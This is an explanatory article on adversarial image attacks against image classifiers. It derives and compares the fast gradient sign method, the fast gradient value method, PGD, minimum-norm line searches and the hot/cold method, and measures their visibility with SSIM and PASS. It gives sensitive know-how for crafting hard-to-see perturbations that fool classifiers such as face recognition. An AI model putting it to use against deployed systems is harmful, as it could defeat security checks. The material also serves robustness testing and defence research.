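# Gradient value attacks and smallest-perturbation searches: making adversarial images with less visible distortion

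## Adversarial images and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that an image classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. In the usual example, a neural network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint computed noise is added, while a person still sees a panda. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original.

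Research on adversarial inputs predates deep learning. In 2004, researchers showed that such inputs existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to compute them for neural networks by following gradients. Later attacks used physical objects, such as printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and black and white stickers that make a classifier misread road signs.

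Methods for making adversarial images differ widely in how much they change the picture. The best-known fast method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel by the same amount and often leaves visible noise. The fast gradient value method (FGV), which takes one step along the raw gradient, distorts the picture less, as do searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

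An attacker cares about visible distortion because a person may see the image. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016) gives the example of a face verification system whose human operator would probably notice a very noisy image even if the face were still recognisable. Visible distortion also matters when testing a model, because a wrong label counts as the model's error only if the image still clearly belongs to its original class, and a smaller change that flips the label exposes a worse fault.

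### Images, labels and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in total, so the image is a point x in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1 and one 8-bit step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Writers on attacks often use "pixel" to mean one of these values.

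The classifier computes a score for each class from x, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A standard rescaling turns the logits into probabilities. If "goldfish" has a logit of 9 and "starfish" has 7, the classifier predicts goldfish, and an attack succeeds as soon as any other class has a higher logit than goldfish. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie.

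Training a classifier requires a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model with parameters θ does worse on image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. An attacker instead keeps θ fixed and computes the loss gradient ∇ₓJ, which describes how the loss changes as the image changes. The gradient is a vector with one entry for each of the image's 150,528 values. The sign of an entry gives the direction in which to move that value to raise the loss, and its magnitude tells how fast the loss rises.

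Backpropagation, which is already used in training, computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Distorting images without the gradient is far less effective. Rozsa and colleagues generated a million slightly distorted handwritten digits this way and tried them on three small networks, and only about 2.2% produced an error.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

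Write δ for the perturbation, so that the altered image is x + δ. Its size depends on the choice of norm, and most papers use a member of one family:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. With p = 2, it is the L2 norm, the Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, the norm approaches the largest absolute change, which is called the L-infinity norm. Some papers also count the changed pixels and call that count L0.

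One perturbation of a 224 by 224 colour image on the 0 to 255 scale could change every value by 1, while another could change only 100 values, by 50 each.

| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 values change by 1 | 150,528 | 388 | 1 |
| 100 values change by 50 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |

The even perturbation is 30 times as large as the concentrated one under L1, but the concentrated one is 50 times as large under L-infinity and about 29% larger under L2. If the concentrated perturbation's change is reduced from 50 steps to 30, its L2 norm drops to 300, below the even one's 388, while the order under L1 and L-infinity stays the same. A claim that one attack makes smaller perturbations than another should therefore specify the norm.

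None of these numbers measures visibility directly. Rozsa and colleagues point out that the perturbation with the smallest norm may still be quite visible in some images, and that changing one pixel along a strong edge is enough to give two nearly identical pictures the largest possible L-infinity distance.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed FGSM as a cheap replacement for the slow optimisation that earlier attacks needed. The altered image is

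x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where ε is the size of the step and sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is exactly zero). A last operation clips any value that has left the valid range, such as 0 to 255, back into it.

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear, which is roughly true for small changes. The perturbation then raises the loss by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ are the entries of the gradient. If the only constraint is an L-infinity limit, meaning that no value may move by more than ε, each term can be maximized separately by setting δᵢ to ε times the sign of gᵢ. The total rise is then ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Moving some of the values by less than ε would not reduce the perturbation's L-infinity size, which depends only on the largest change.

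The same sum explains why tiny changes are enough. If the gradient entries have average magnitude m, the rise is εmn, which grows with the number of values n while the largest change stays at ε. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a single 8-bit step, n is 150,528 and ε is 1/255, so the rise is about 590m. With random noise of the same maximum size, the positive and negative contributions cancel on average, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that in many cases such noise has essentially no effect.

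They used an ε of 0.007 for the panda, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network rescales its inputs. Their larger tests used larger values. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a more elaborate neural network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, an ε of 0.1 in rescaled units gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%. A change of a quarter of the full brightness range, as in the MNIST test, is clearly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits easily. But people can notice a change even when the digits stay legible.

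The argument is exact only for a linear model. In a test on a logistic regression that separates threes from sevens, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit, raising the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network departs from its linear approximation as the step grows, so FGSM gives only a good guess at the most damaging perturbation.

### Why equal steps show up as noise

FGSM discards the magnitudes in the gradient. A pixel in a blank wall behind the subject may have almost no influence on the label, but its gradient is rarely exactly zero, so FGSM changes it by the same ε as a pixel on the subject's eye. Rozsa and colleagues observed that FGSM perturbations cover almost the entire image, including the background, and look like dense random noise.

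Such noise is easier to see on a plain surface than on a textured one, an effect vision researchers call texture masking. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this by shifting small patches of 3 by 3 pixels by 100 steps. The patches are easy to spot in smooth regions of a photograph and hard to find in textured ones. Visibility also depends on background brightness. The paper adopts a formula that puts the smallest noticeable change at 3 steps over mid-grey, 6 over white and 20 over black. By that formula, an ε of 8 steps, a common limit in robustness tests, is unnoticeable in deep shadow but visible on a grey wall. The formula leaves out texture, so it is only a rough guide to real photographs.

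A larger ε makes a wrong label more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to detect, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes in describing its implementation of FGSM. Detection also depends on whether the person can compare the adversarial image with the original. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that anyone who has both images can isolate the perturbation and always see it, whereas judging a single image is hard when the norm is small.

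### Two attack problems

An attacker wants a wrong label and a small perturbation, but a smaller perturbation is less likely to change the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 100 attack implementations and sorts attacks by which of these two aims is the goal and which is the constraint.

A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damage within a set limit:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

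A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the top label of x + δ differing from y

In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid image. FGSM is a one-step method for the fixed-budget problem under the L-infinity norm. The first attack on deep image classifiers, by Szegedy and colleagues, addressed the minimum-norm problem.

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe it as repeated steps of size α along the sign of the loss gradient, each followed by a projection Π back into the set of allowed images: xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))). They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They take this as evidence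 that other attacks using only gradients are unlikely to do much better.

A fixed-budget attack gives a success rate at one limit, such as 8/255, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. Suppose the distances for five images are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 steps. The success rate is then two in five at a limit of 2 steps and four in five at a limit of 8, and the median, 3 steps, is the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on at least half the images. A fixed-budget attack at 8 steps would have given only the four in five. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) argue for minimum-norm attacks in *HO-FMN* because one set of results describes a model's robustness at every budget. The search must come close to the true minimum, however, because finding a distance of 12 steps when 4 would have been enough makes the model look more robust than it is.

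A one-step method can also address the second problem in a limited way. Rozsa and colleagues run a line search along the direction of the FGSM sign vector to find the shortest step that changes the label. This finds the smallest perturbation only in that direction, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that a less visible one may lie in another.

### Access and targets

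FGSM and PGD need the loss gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few outsiders have such access, but Vassilev and colleagues justify studying it because it lets a tester measure a model against the worst case.

With black-box access, the attacker can only send in images and read the output, so the practical options depend heavily on how much the output contains. If the system returns confidence scores or logits, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. With label-only access, which some papers call decision-based, the system returns only the final label, and the attacker has to search for where that label changes. The attacker can also do without scores by making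 the image on a different model with white-box access and relying on transfer, the tendency of an image made for one classifier to be mislabelled by another.

Attacks differ as well in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular label t of the attacker's choosing, for instance the identity of an authorised user in a face recognition system. In FGSM the change is small: the attacker computes the loss for t instead of the correct label and steps so as to lower it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted form as

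x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) explain in *Adversarial Examples* that untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones because more outcomes count as success. One way to build an untargeted attack is to run a targeted attack against several classes and keep the smallest perturbation. The smallest untargeted perturbation of an image can therefore never exceed the smallest targeted one, so a targeted distance from one paper and an untargeted distance from another do not belong in the same ranking.

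## The fast gradient value method

The fast gradient value method is FGSM without the sign function. Rozsa and colleagues, who named it in 2016, take the loss gradient itself as the direction of the perturbation:

η = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

The altered image is x′ = x + c · η, where the positive number c scales the step. FGV keeps the gradient's magnitudes, unlike FGSM, so a pixel with ten times its neighbour's gradient changes ten times as much.

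Rozsa and colleagues reason that an attacker has to change pixels with larger gradients more than the rest to raise the loss effectively with minimal distortion. FGV therefore changes almost nothing on a blank wall, where FGSM leaves noise.

Besides smaller distortion, Rozsa and colleagues wanted several different adversarial images of each picture to use as extra training data. The raw gradient leads to different images from those that FGSM finds.

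### Earlier steps along the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues used this direction before it had a name, in their 2014 paper on FGSM. They mention adding the scaled gradient to an image as an option for adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial images to resist them. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its derivative can't be used to predict how the attack would change if the model's parameters changed. The scaled gradient varies smoothly with the parameters, so training can account for the attacker's reaction. In practice, this helped the model much less than training with FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues suggest was perhaps because the images were easier to classify correctly.

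*Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) derives the step from a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm. It treats the probability p of the correct class as linear and finds the perturbation within the limit that lowers p the most. This is a step of the full permitted length against the gradient of p, although the printed formula omits the minus sign. The step points the same way as FGV because the gradient of cross-entropy, −log p, is −∇p/p, and dividing by the positive number p changes only the length.

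Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, write the step as

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

where g is the loss gradient, and give the FGSM step as its counterpart for the L-infinity norm. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, apply the L2 version to word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents words. They use it to train better classifiers rather than to attack them, because a perturbed embedding no longer corresponds to any word.

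*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) defines a different step, called "virtual". It also has a fixed L2 size, but it needs no label and follows the direction in which the model's predicted probabilities as a whole change fastest.

Dividing by ‖g‖₂ matters when the step has a fixed size, because the length of the raw gradient varies widely between images. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the derivative for that class is −0.1, and at 0.999 it is −0.001. The gradient at the pixels shrinks roughly in proportion, so a value of c that changes an uncertain prediction may be too small to change a confident one. FGV doesn't need the division because a search sets c separately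 for each image.

### The saving in L2 size

We can work out how much smaller the FGV perturbation is from the linear approximation used for FGSM, in which a small perturbation δ raises the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the loss by R.

FGSM moves every pixel by ε and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. It therefore needs ε = R/‖g‖₁. Since all n pixels move by ε, the L2 size of the perturbation is

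√n · ε = √n · R / ‖g‖₁

FGV moves pixel i by c·gᵢ and raises the loss by c(g₁² + … + gₙ²) = c‖g‖₂². It needs c = R/‖g‖₂², and the L2 size is

c · ‖g‖₂ = R / ‖g‖₂

Dividing the first size by the second gives

√n · ‖g‖₂ / ‖g‖₁

The desired rise R cancels, so the ratio depends only on the gradient. It is never below 1, because the L1 norm of a vector with n entries is at most √n times its L2 norm (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). It equals 1 only if all the entries have the same magnitude, and then the two methods take the same step. If some entries are zero, FGSM does not change those pixels, and n should count only the nonzero entries.

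The ratio is larger when the gradient is spread less evenly over the image. If the entries follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average magnitude is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The L1 norm is then about 0.80nσ and the L2 norm about σ√n, so the ratio is √(π/2), or about 1.25. FGV here needs an L2 size about 20% smaller than FGSM's. If 1% of the pixels share nearly all of the gradient equally and the rest have tiny values, the ratio is close to √100 = 10.

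Under the L1 norm the saving is the square of this ratio, so the same two gradients give factors of about 1.57 and 100.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss by 1 on a four-pixel image whose gradient is (6, 2, 1, 1). The L1 norm of the gradient is 10 and its squared L2 norm is 36 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 42. FGSM therefore moves each pixel by 1/10, and FGV moves each pixel by 1/42 of its gradient. The attacker could also change only the first pixel, by 1/6.

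| Step | Changes to the four pixels | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.100, 0.100, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| FGV | 0.143, 0.048, 0.024, 0.024 | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.143 |
| First pixel only | 0.167, 0, 0, 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

FGV cuts the L2 size by 23% and the sum of the changes by 40%, but raises the largest single change by 43%.

Adjusting two pixels shows why the FGV perturbation has a smaller L2 size. Starting from the FGSM perturbation, the attacker can reduce the change to the last pixel by 0.006 and increase the change to the first by 0.001. The loss stays the same because the first pixel has six times the influence, but the sum of squared changes falls from 0.0400 to about 0.0390. Similar adjustments keep lowering the sum until every change is proportional to its pixel's gradient, which gives the FGV perturbation.

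FGV also draws more of the rise in loss from the pixels with the largest gradients. Each pixel's share of the rise is proportional to the square of its gradient, so the first pixel contributes 36/42, or 86%, compared with 60% under FGSM.

### Each step is best under its own norm

Each of the three steps in the table has the smallest size in one column. This holds for any gradient, because the rise in the linearised loss obeys three inequalities:

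- g · δ ≤ ‖g‖₁ · ‖δ‖∞
- g · δ ≤ ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂
- g · δ ≤ ‖g‖∞ · ‖δ‖₁

The first inequality implies that any perturbation that raises the loss by R has an L-infinity size of at least R/‖g‖₁, which is the size FGSM uses. The second gives a minimum L2 size of R/‖g‖₂, which is the size FGV uses. The third gives a minimum L1 size of R divided by the largest gradient entry, which is achieved by changing only the pixel with that entry. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, list the same three directions as steepest ascent under the three norms and note that the L1 version changes only one or a few pixels.

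The case for FGV therefore holds if distortion is measured by L2 or L1 size, but not if it is measured by the largest single change. The steepest direction follows the gradient only under L2. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the two can be quite different under other norms, and that attacks typically use the steepest direction for the norm that limits their perturbation.

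The largest change can increase by much more than in the four-pixel example. For the same rise in loss, FGV's L-infinity size is ‖g‖∞ · ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂² times FGSM's. In a 224 by 224 colour image with Gaussian gradients, the largest of the 150,528 entries is typically about 4.6 standard deviations, which makes the factor about 3.7. FGV's perturbation is then 20% smaller in L2 size, but its largest change is nearly four times as big. Yuan and colleagues write that FGV puts no constraint on each pixel and can produce larger local differences.

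Neither number is enough to tell which image looks better. Rozsa and colleagues found that FGV images scored higher than FGSM images on PASS, their measure of perceptual similarity, even though FGV changes some individual pixels more.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) goes further in criticising the sign. It describes the gap between the gradient and the actual perturbation as a bias that may keep sign-based attacks from raising the loss as much as possible. The size ratio above measures this gap, since it is 1 divided by the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g). For Gaussian gradients the angle is about 37 degrees. But the criticism cannot be right for a single small step under an L-infinity limit, because no other step within that limit raises the linearised loss more. It could only hold for a different norm, for larger or repeated steps (which *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023)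 tests with the raw gradient), or for transfer to other models.

All of these comparisons assume a linear loss, but a real network's loss is nonlinear. Huang and colleagues found on MNIST that gradient steps lowered accuracy significantly more than sign steps of equal L2 size, which is some evidence that the L2 advantage holds without that assumption.

### The search for the shortest step

The gradient gives FGV a direction but no length. Rozsa and colleagues find the length with the line search they also use for FGSM. They first add increasing multiples of the direction to the original image, with growing increments, until the label changes. They then use a binary search to narrow down the shortest successful step between the last multiple that kept the label and the first that changed it.

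Suppose the search measures a step's length by its largest pixel change and doubles the length each time, and the label changes at 11.3. The classifier keeps its original label at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and changes it at 16. The binary search then tries the midpoint, 12, where the label has changed, so the shortest step that changes it is between 8 and 12. At 10 the label has not changed, which leaves 10 to 12. Each test halves the interval, so ten midpoint tests reduce its width from 8 to less than 0.01.

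The attack takes little computation because the direction never changes. It needs one backward pass for the gradient and then one forward pass for each length tested, whereas the earlier optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues computes the gradient many times.

The result is not always the shortest successful step, even along this one line. The line may cross a thin region where the label is wrong before it reaches the point beyond which the label stays wrong. If the label is wrong between 5 and 6 and again from 13 onwards, the doubling search tests 4 and 8, misses the first region and returns 13. Smaller increments make this less likely but require more forward passes.

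### Whole-number pixel values

Rozsa and colleagues generate only images whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, as in an 8-bit file. FGSM with a whole-number ε keeps every pixel value whole, but FGV produces fractional changes. With the gradient (6, 2, 1, 1) and c = 0.4, the changes are 2.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which round to 2, 1, 0 and 0. Rounding reduces the linearised increase in loss from 16.8 to 14, so the search may need a longer step than it would without rounding.

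Rounding also makes the perturbation sparse, because any pixel value that should move by less than half a step stays the same. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016) includes an FGV image of a tiger shark whose perturbation has a largest change of 1 and an L2 size of 15.84. If every changed value moves by exactly 1, the L2 size is the square root of the number of changed values, so only about 251 of the 150,528 values differ from the original. An FGSM step of 1 changes nearly all of them and has an L2 size of about 388.

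A long step can push pixels to the limits of 0 and 255, and the perturbation is then no longer proportional to the gradient. A pixel that starts at 250 can rise by only 5, however large its gradient. Once the pixels with the largest gradients reach a limit, they stop changing, while pixels with smaller gradients continue to change.

### When the search finds nothing

According to Rozsa and colleagues, the attack fails if the gradient is exactly zero at every pixel, or if no step along it, however long, changes the label.

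A zero gradient gives neither FGV nor FGSM a direction, since the sign of zero is also zero. Rounding can cause this. If the correct class's probability rounds to 1 and every other probability rounds to 0, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to every logit is zero, and backpropagation gives a zero gradient at every pixel. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by roughly 90 or more, although a smaller lead can be enough if the tiny derivatives round to zero in lower layers.

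No step length is guaranteed to work, because the gradient describes the loss only near the original image. Further out, the loss may level off or fall again. The search also ends once c is large enough that every pixel with a positive gradient is at 255 and every pixel with a negative gradient is at 0, since a longer step then changes nothing. FGV and FGSM reach the same final image because it depends only on the signs of the gradient. They pass through different images on the way, so one may find an image that the model mislabels when the other does not.

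Neither failure shows that the classifier is robust on that image, because a short step in another direction may still lead to a wrong label. Success can be misleading too, because the line search accepts any step that changes the label. Rozsa and colleagues note that some of the resulting perturbations are highly perceptible, and they do not count those images as adversarial.

### Smaller perturbations in other directions

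The shortest successful step along the gradient is usually longer than the smallest perturbation that changes the label. One reason is that the network is nonlinear, so the best direction at the original image may be a poor one a short distance away. But the two lengths can differ even if every logit is a linear function of the pixels.

The FGV direction lowers the score of the correct class against all the other classes at once. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_j the logit of a wrong class and p_j its probability, the gradient of cross-entropy is

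∇J = Σ p_j · (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Each bracket is the direction that closes the gap to one class most efficiently under L2. The gradient is an average of these directions, weighted by probability, whereas the attacker needs to reach only one of the classes.

Suppose that an image has two pixels and that two wrong classes, A and B, both have logits 2 below that of the correct class. Raising the first pixel by 1 closes the gap to A by 1 and leaves the gap to B unchanged, and raising the second pixel does the reverse. A and B have equal probabilities, so the gradient points along the diagonal and FGV raises both pixels equally. The label changes once both have risen by 2, which gives an L2 size of √8, or about 2.83. Raising only one pixel by 2 also changes the label, with a size of 2, so FGV's perturbation is 41% larger than necessary even though its line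 search found the exact crossing point. With only two classes in total, the average has a single term, and the FGV direction is the best one under L2 in a linear model.

Huang and colleagues avoid the averaging by treating the wrong classes one at a time. For each class, they compute the smallest step that would close the gap if the model's probabilities were linear, then keep the shortest of these steps. In their MNIST test, this step was slightly but consistently more effective than the loss gradient. However, it requires a separate gradient for each class, which means 1,000 times the work for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

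### The hot/cold method

FGSM and FGV together give at most two adversarial images per picture, too few for the varied training data that Rozsa and colleagues wanted. Their hot/cold method produces a direction for every wrong class. The attacker chooses a target class t (hot) and pushes the image towards it and away from the current class y (cold).

The method starts at the logits. The attacker builds a vector ω with one entry per class:

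- |z_t| for the hot class
- −z_y for the cold class
- 0 for every other class

Backpropagation then carries ω down to the pixels, just as it normally carries the derivatives of the loss. The result is approximately

η = |z_t| · ∇ₓz_t − z_y · ∇ₓz_y

A step along η raises the target's logit and lowers the current one. The length comes from the same line search as in FGV.

FGV can be described the same way, but with a different starting vector. The vector's entries are the derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the logits. For each wrong class, the entry is that class's probability, and for the current class, it is the probability minus 1. For a photograph with logits of 9 for goldfish, 7 for starfish, 5 for turtle and −1 for bee, the probabilities are about 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% and 0.004%.

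| Method | Goldfish | Starfish | Turtle | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | −0.133 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.00004 |
| Hot/cold, target starfish | −9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hot/cold, target turtle | −9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Hot/cold, target bee | −9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the proportions within a row matter, since the line search sets the length. FGV and the hot/cold vector for starfish have similar proportions here, so they lead to similar perturbations. The hot/cold vectors for turtle and bee lead to different perturbations because FGV gives those classes almost no weight.

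The starting vector contains no probabilities, so it does not shrink to zero as the model becomes confident. This may be why the hot/cold method with the highest-scoring wrong class succeeded on nearly 100% of images for each of the eight networks that Rozsa and colleagues tested.

Each image has one hot/cold direction for every wrong class. That gives nine directions for a digit in MNIST, which has ten classes, and 999 for a photograph in the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000. Rozsa and colleagues used the 20 highest-scoring wrong classes for 15 photographs from each ImageNet class, turning 15,000 photographs into 300,000 altered ones. They made more training images by extending some perturbations past the point where the label changes, for example by 5%.

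Choosing a hot class does not guarantee that the altered image will receive that label. The line search finds the closest misclassification along the direction, and a third class may score higher than the current class before the hot class does. An attacker who needs a particular label has to continue the search until that label appears.

Rozsa and colleagues chose the weights in ω for practical reasons and did not derive them from a minimisation. They found that any positive value for the hot class and any negative value for the cold class helped, and they preferred the network's logits because these capture the relative scale of the two classes. For a linear model under L2, the shortest step to the boundary between two classes uses equal and opposite weights, such as −1 and 1. Hot/cold comes close to this when the two logits are similar. If the logit gradients of all classes are equally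 long and mutually perpendicular, the hot/cold step to the starfish boundary in the example is less than 1% longer than the shortest step, but the step to the bee boundary is 28% longer.

The logits also have no natural zero point. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the starfish weights from −9 and 7 to −19 and 17, and the bee weights from −9 and 1 to −19 and 9. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore give different hot/cold directions for the same picture and target, even though their FGV directions are identical.

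## Measured differences between gradient value and gradient sign images

FGV perturbations have a smaller L2 norm than FGSM perturbations but a larger maximum change, so norms alone can't show whether FGV images look better. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa and colleagues compare the two methods using their own perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS). PASS extends the structural similarity index (SSIM), which vision researchers developed to judge compressed images.

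### The structural similarity index

SSIM compares two images one small patch at a time. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values in a patch of the original, μ′ and σ′ those of the same patch in the altered image, and cov the covariance between the two patches. The patch's score is the product of three factors:

- luminance: (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)
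- structure: (cov + C₃) / (σσ′ + C₃)

The luminance factor drops below 1 if the patch's average brightness changes, the contrast factor drops if the spread of its values changes, and the structure factor drops if its light and dark areas no longer match the original's. The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. Rozsa and colleagues place an 11 by 11 patch around every pixel, give more weight to values near its centre, and average the scores over the whole image, which gives 1 for identical images.

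Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on the image being perturbed. If noise randomly raises or lowers each pixel value by 8, a perfectly flat patch has an SSIM of 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or about 0.48, with the usual constants for 8-bit images (C₂ about 58.5 and C₃ half of that). A textured patch with a standard deviation of 40 has an SSIM of about 0.98. FGSM therefore loses SSIM mostly on plain backgrounds, which FGV hardly changes.

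*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) shows two altered versions of one handwritten digit. The alterations are nearly equal in L1 norm (10.95 and 10.88), L2 norm (2.69 and 2.67) and largest single change (1.0 and 0.99), but the images' SSIM scores are 0.39 and 0.58. The paper describes the first image as destroyed beyond recognition and the second as easy for a person to classify.

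### Alignment and the PASS threshold

A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but many of its pixel values change, which lowers SSIM and increases the norms. Rozsa and colleagues argue that a network should classify such an image correctly, so the shift should not count against the image in their score. Before computing SSIM, they align the altered image with the original using a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate, stretch or tilt a flat picture as if the camera had moved.

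The alignment chooses the homography that maximises the enhanced correlation coefficient (ECC). It subtracts each image's mean pixel value and divides the result by its L2 length, so a uniform change of brightness or contrast doesn't affect the match. It then minimises the distance between the two resulting vectors, which maximises their correlation r because the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2r. PASS is the SSIM between the original and the aligned image.

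According to *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016), the alignment stops after at most 100 iterations, and both steps use greyscale images. A colour change that leaves the grey level the same therefore does not lower PASS. Neither FGSM nor FGV moves the subject of the picture, so alignment should make little difference and PASS should be close to plain SSIM.

Earlier papers assumed that adversarial perturbations were imperceptible but did not define the word. Rozsa and colleagues turn the assumption into an explicit condition with a minimum score τ:

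minimise d(x, x′) subject to the label of x′ differing from y and PASS(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here d is any measure of difference, such as the L2 norm or 1 − PASS. The suitable τ depends on the network and the dataset.

The condition depends on how well PASS reflects what people see. Rozsa and colleagues base PASS on earlier vision research and report no test in which people looked at FGSM and FGV images, so any mismatch between SSIM and human judgement would also affect PASS.

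### Handwritten digits

The first comparison used MNIST digits and three copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, each trained from a different random start. On average, FGV images had significantly higher PASS than FGSM images, but also noticeably larger L-infinity norms. The paper plots these averages as bars without giving their values.

FGV and FGSM both turn one image of a 9 into a 4. The FGV image has a PASS of 0.979 and a largest change of 22, compared with 0.727 and 13 for the FGSM image. The hot/cold method has a PASS of 0.977 when it targets the most similar class, and 0.965 when it targets the second most similar class and turns the 9 into a 2.

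The L2 figures for this digit are less reliable. The paper lists an L2 size per pixel of 0.196 for FGV and 0.990 for FGSM, but FGSM's largest change to any pixel is 13, which is too small to produce 0.990. Even if all 784 pixels of a 28 by 28 digit changed by 13, the L2 size would be 364, or 0.464 per pixel. One of the two FGSM figures must be a misprint or use a different scale.

Rozsa and colleagues also generated hot/cold images with the raw direction and with only its signs. Taking the signs significantly reduced PASS. This supports the explanation that the sign function causes the extra distortion, since the effect appears for directions towards several target classes as well as for the loss gradient. Extending the perturbation by 5% past the point where the label changes also lowered PASS.

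### A goldfish on two networks

The same paper gives figures for an ImageNet photograph of a goldfish. The attacks target GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from 2014, and ResNet-152, a more accurate 152-layer network from 2015. The L2 column below gives the L2 norm divided by the number of pixels (50,176).

| Network | Method | New label | PASS | L2 per pixel | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | FGSM | Starfish | 0.341 | 0.162 | 21 |
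| GoogLeNet | FGV | Loggerhead turtle | 0.663 | 0.089 | 120 |
| GoogLeNet | Hot/cold, most similar class | Mud turtle | 0.986 | 0.012 | 25 |
| GoogLeNet | Hot/cold, 13th most similar | Box turtle | 0.975 | 0.016 | 25 |
| ResNet-152 | FGSM | Cock | 0.917 | 0.031 | 4 |
| ResNet-152 | FGV | Blowfish | 0.983 | 0.012 | 17 |
| ResNet-152 | Hot/cold, most similar class | Bee | 0.992 | 0.008 | 14 |
| ResNet-152 | Hot/cold, 13th most similar | Cock | 0.997 | 0.004 | 7 |

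On both networks, FGV has a smaller L2 size and a higher PASS than FGSM, but its largest change is four to six times as large. The L2 sizes differ by factors of about 1.8 and 2.6, more than the factor of 1.25 that the linear approximation gives for Gaussian gradients. But the approximation assumes that both methods raise the loss equally, and here they end at different labels.

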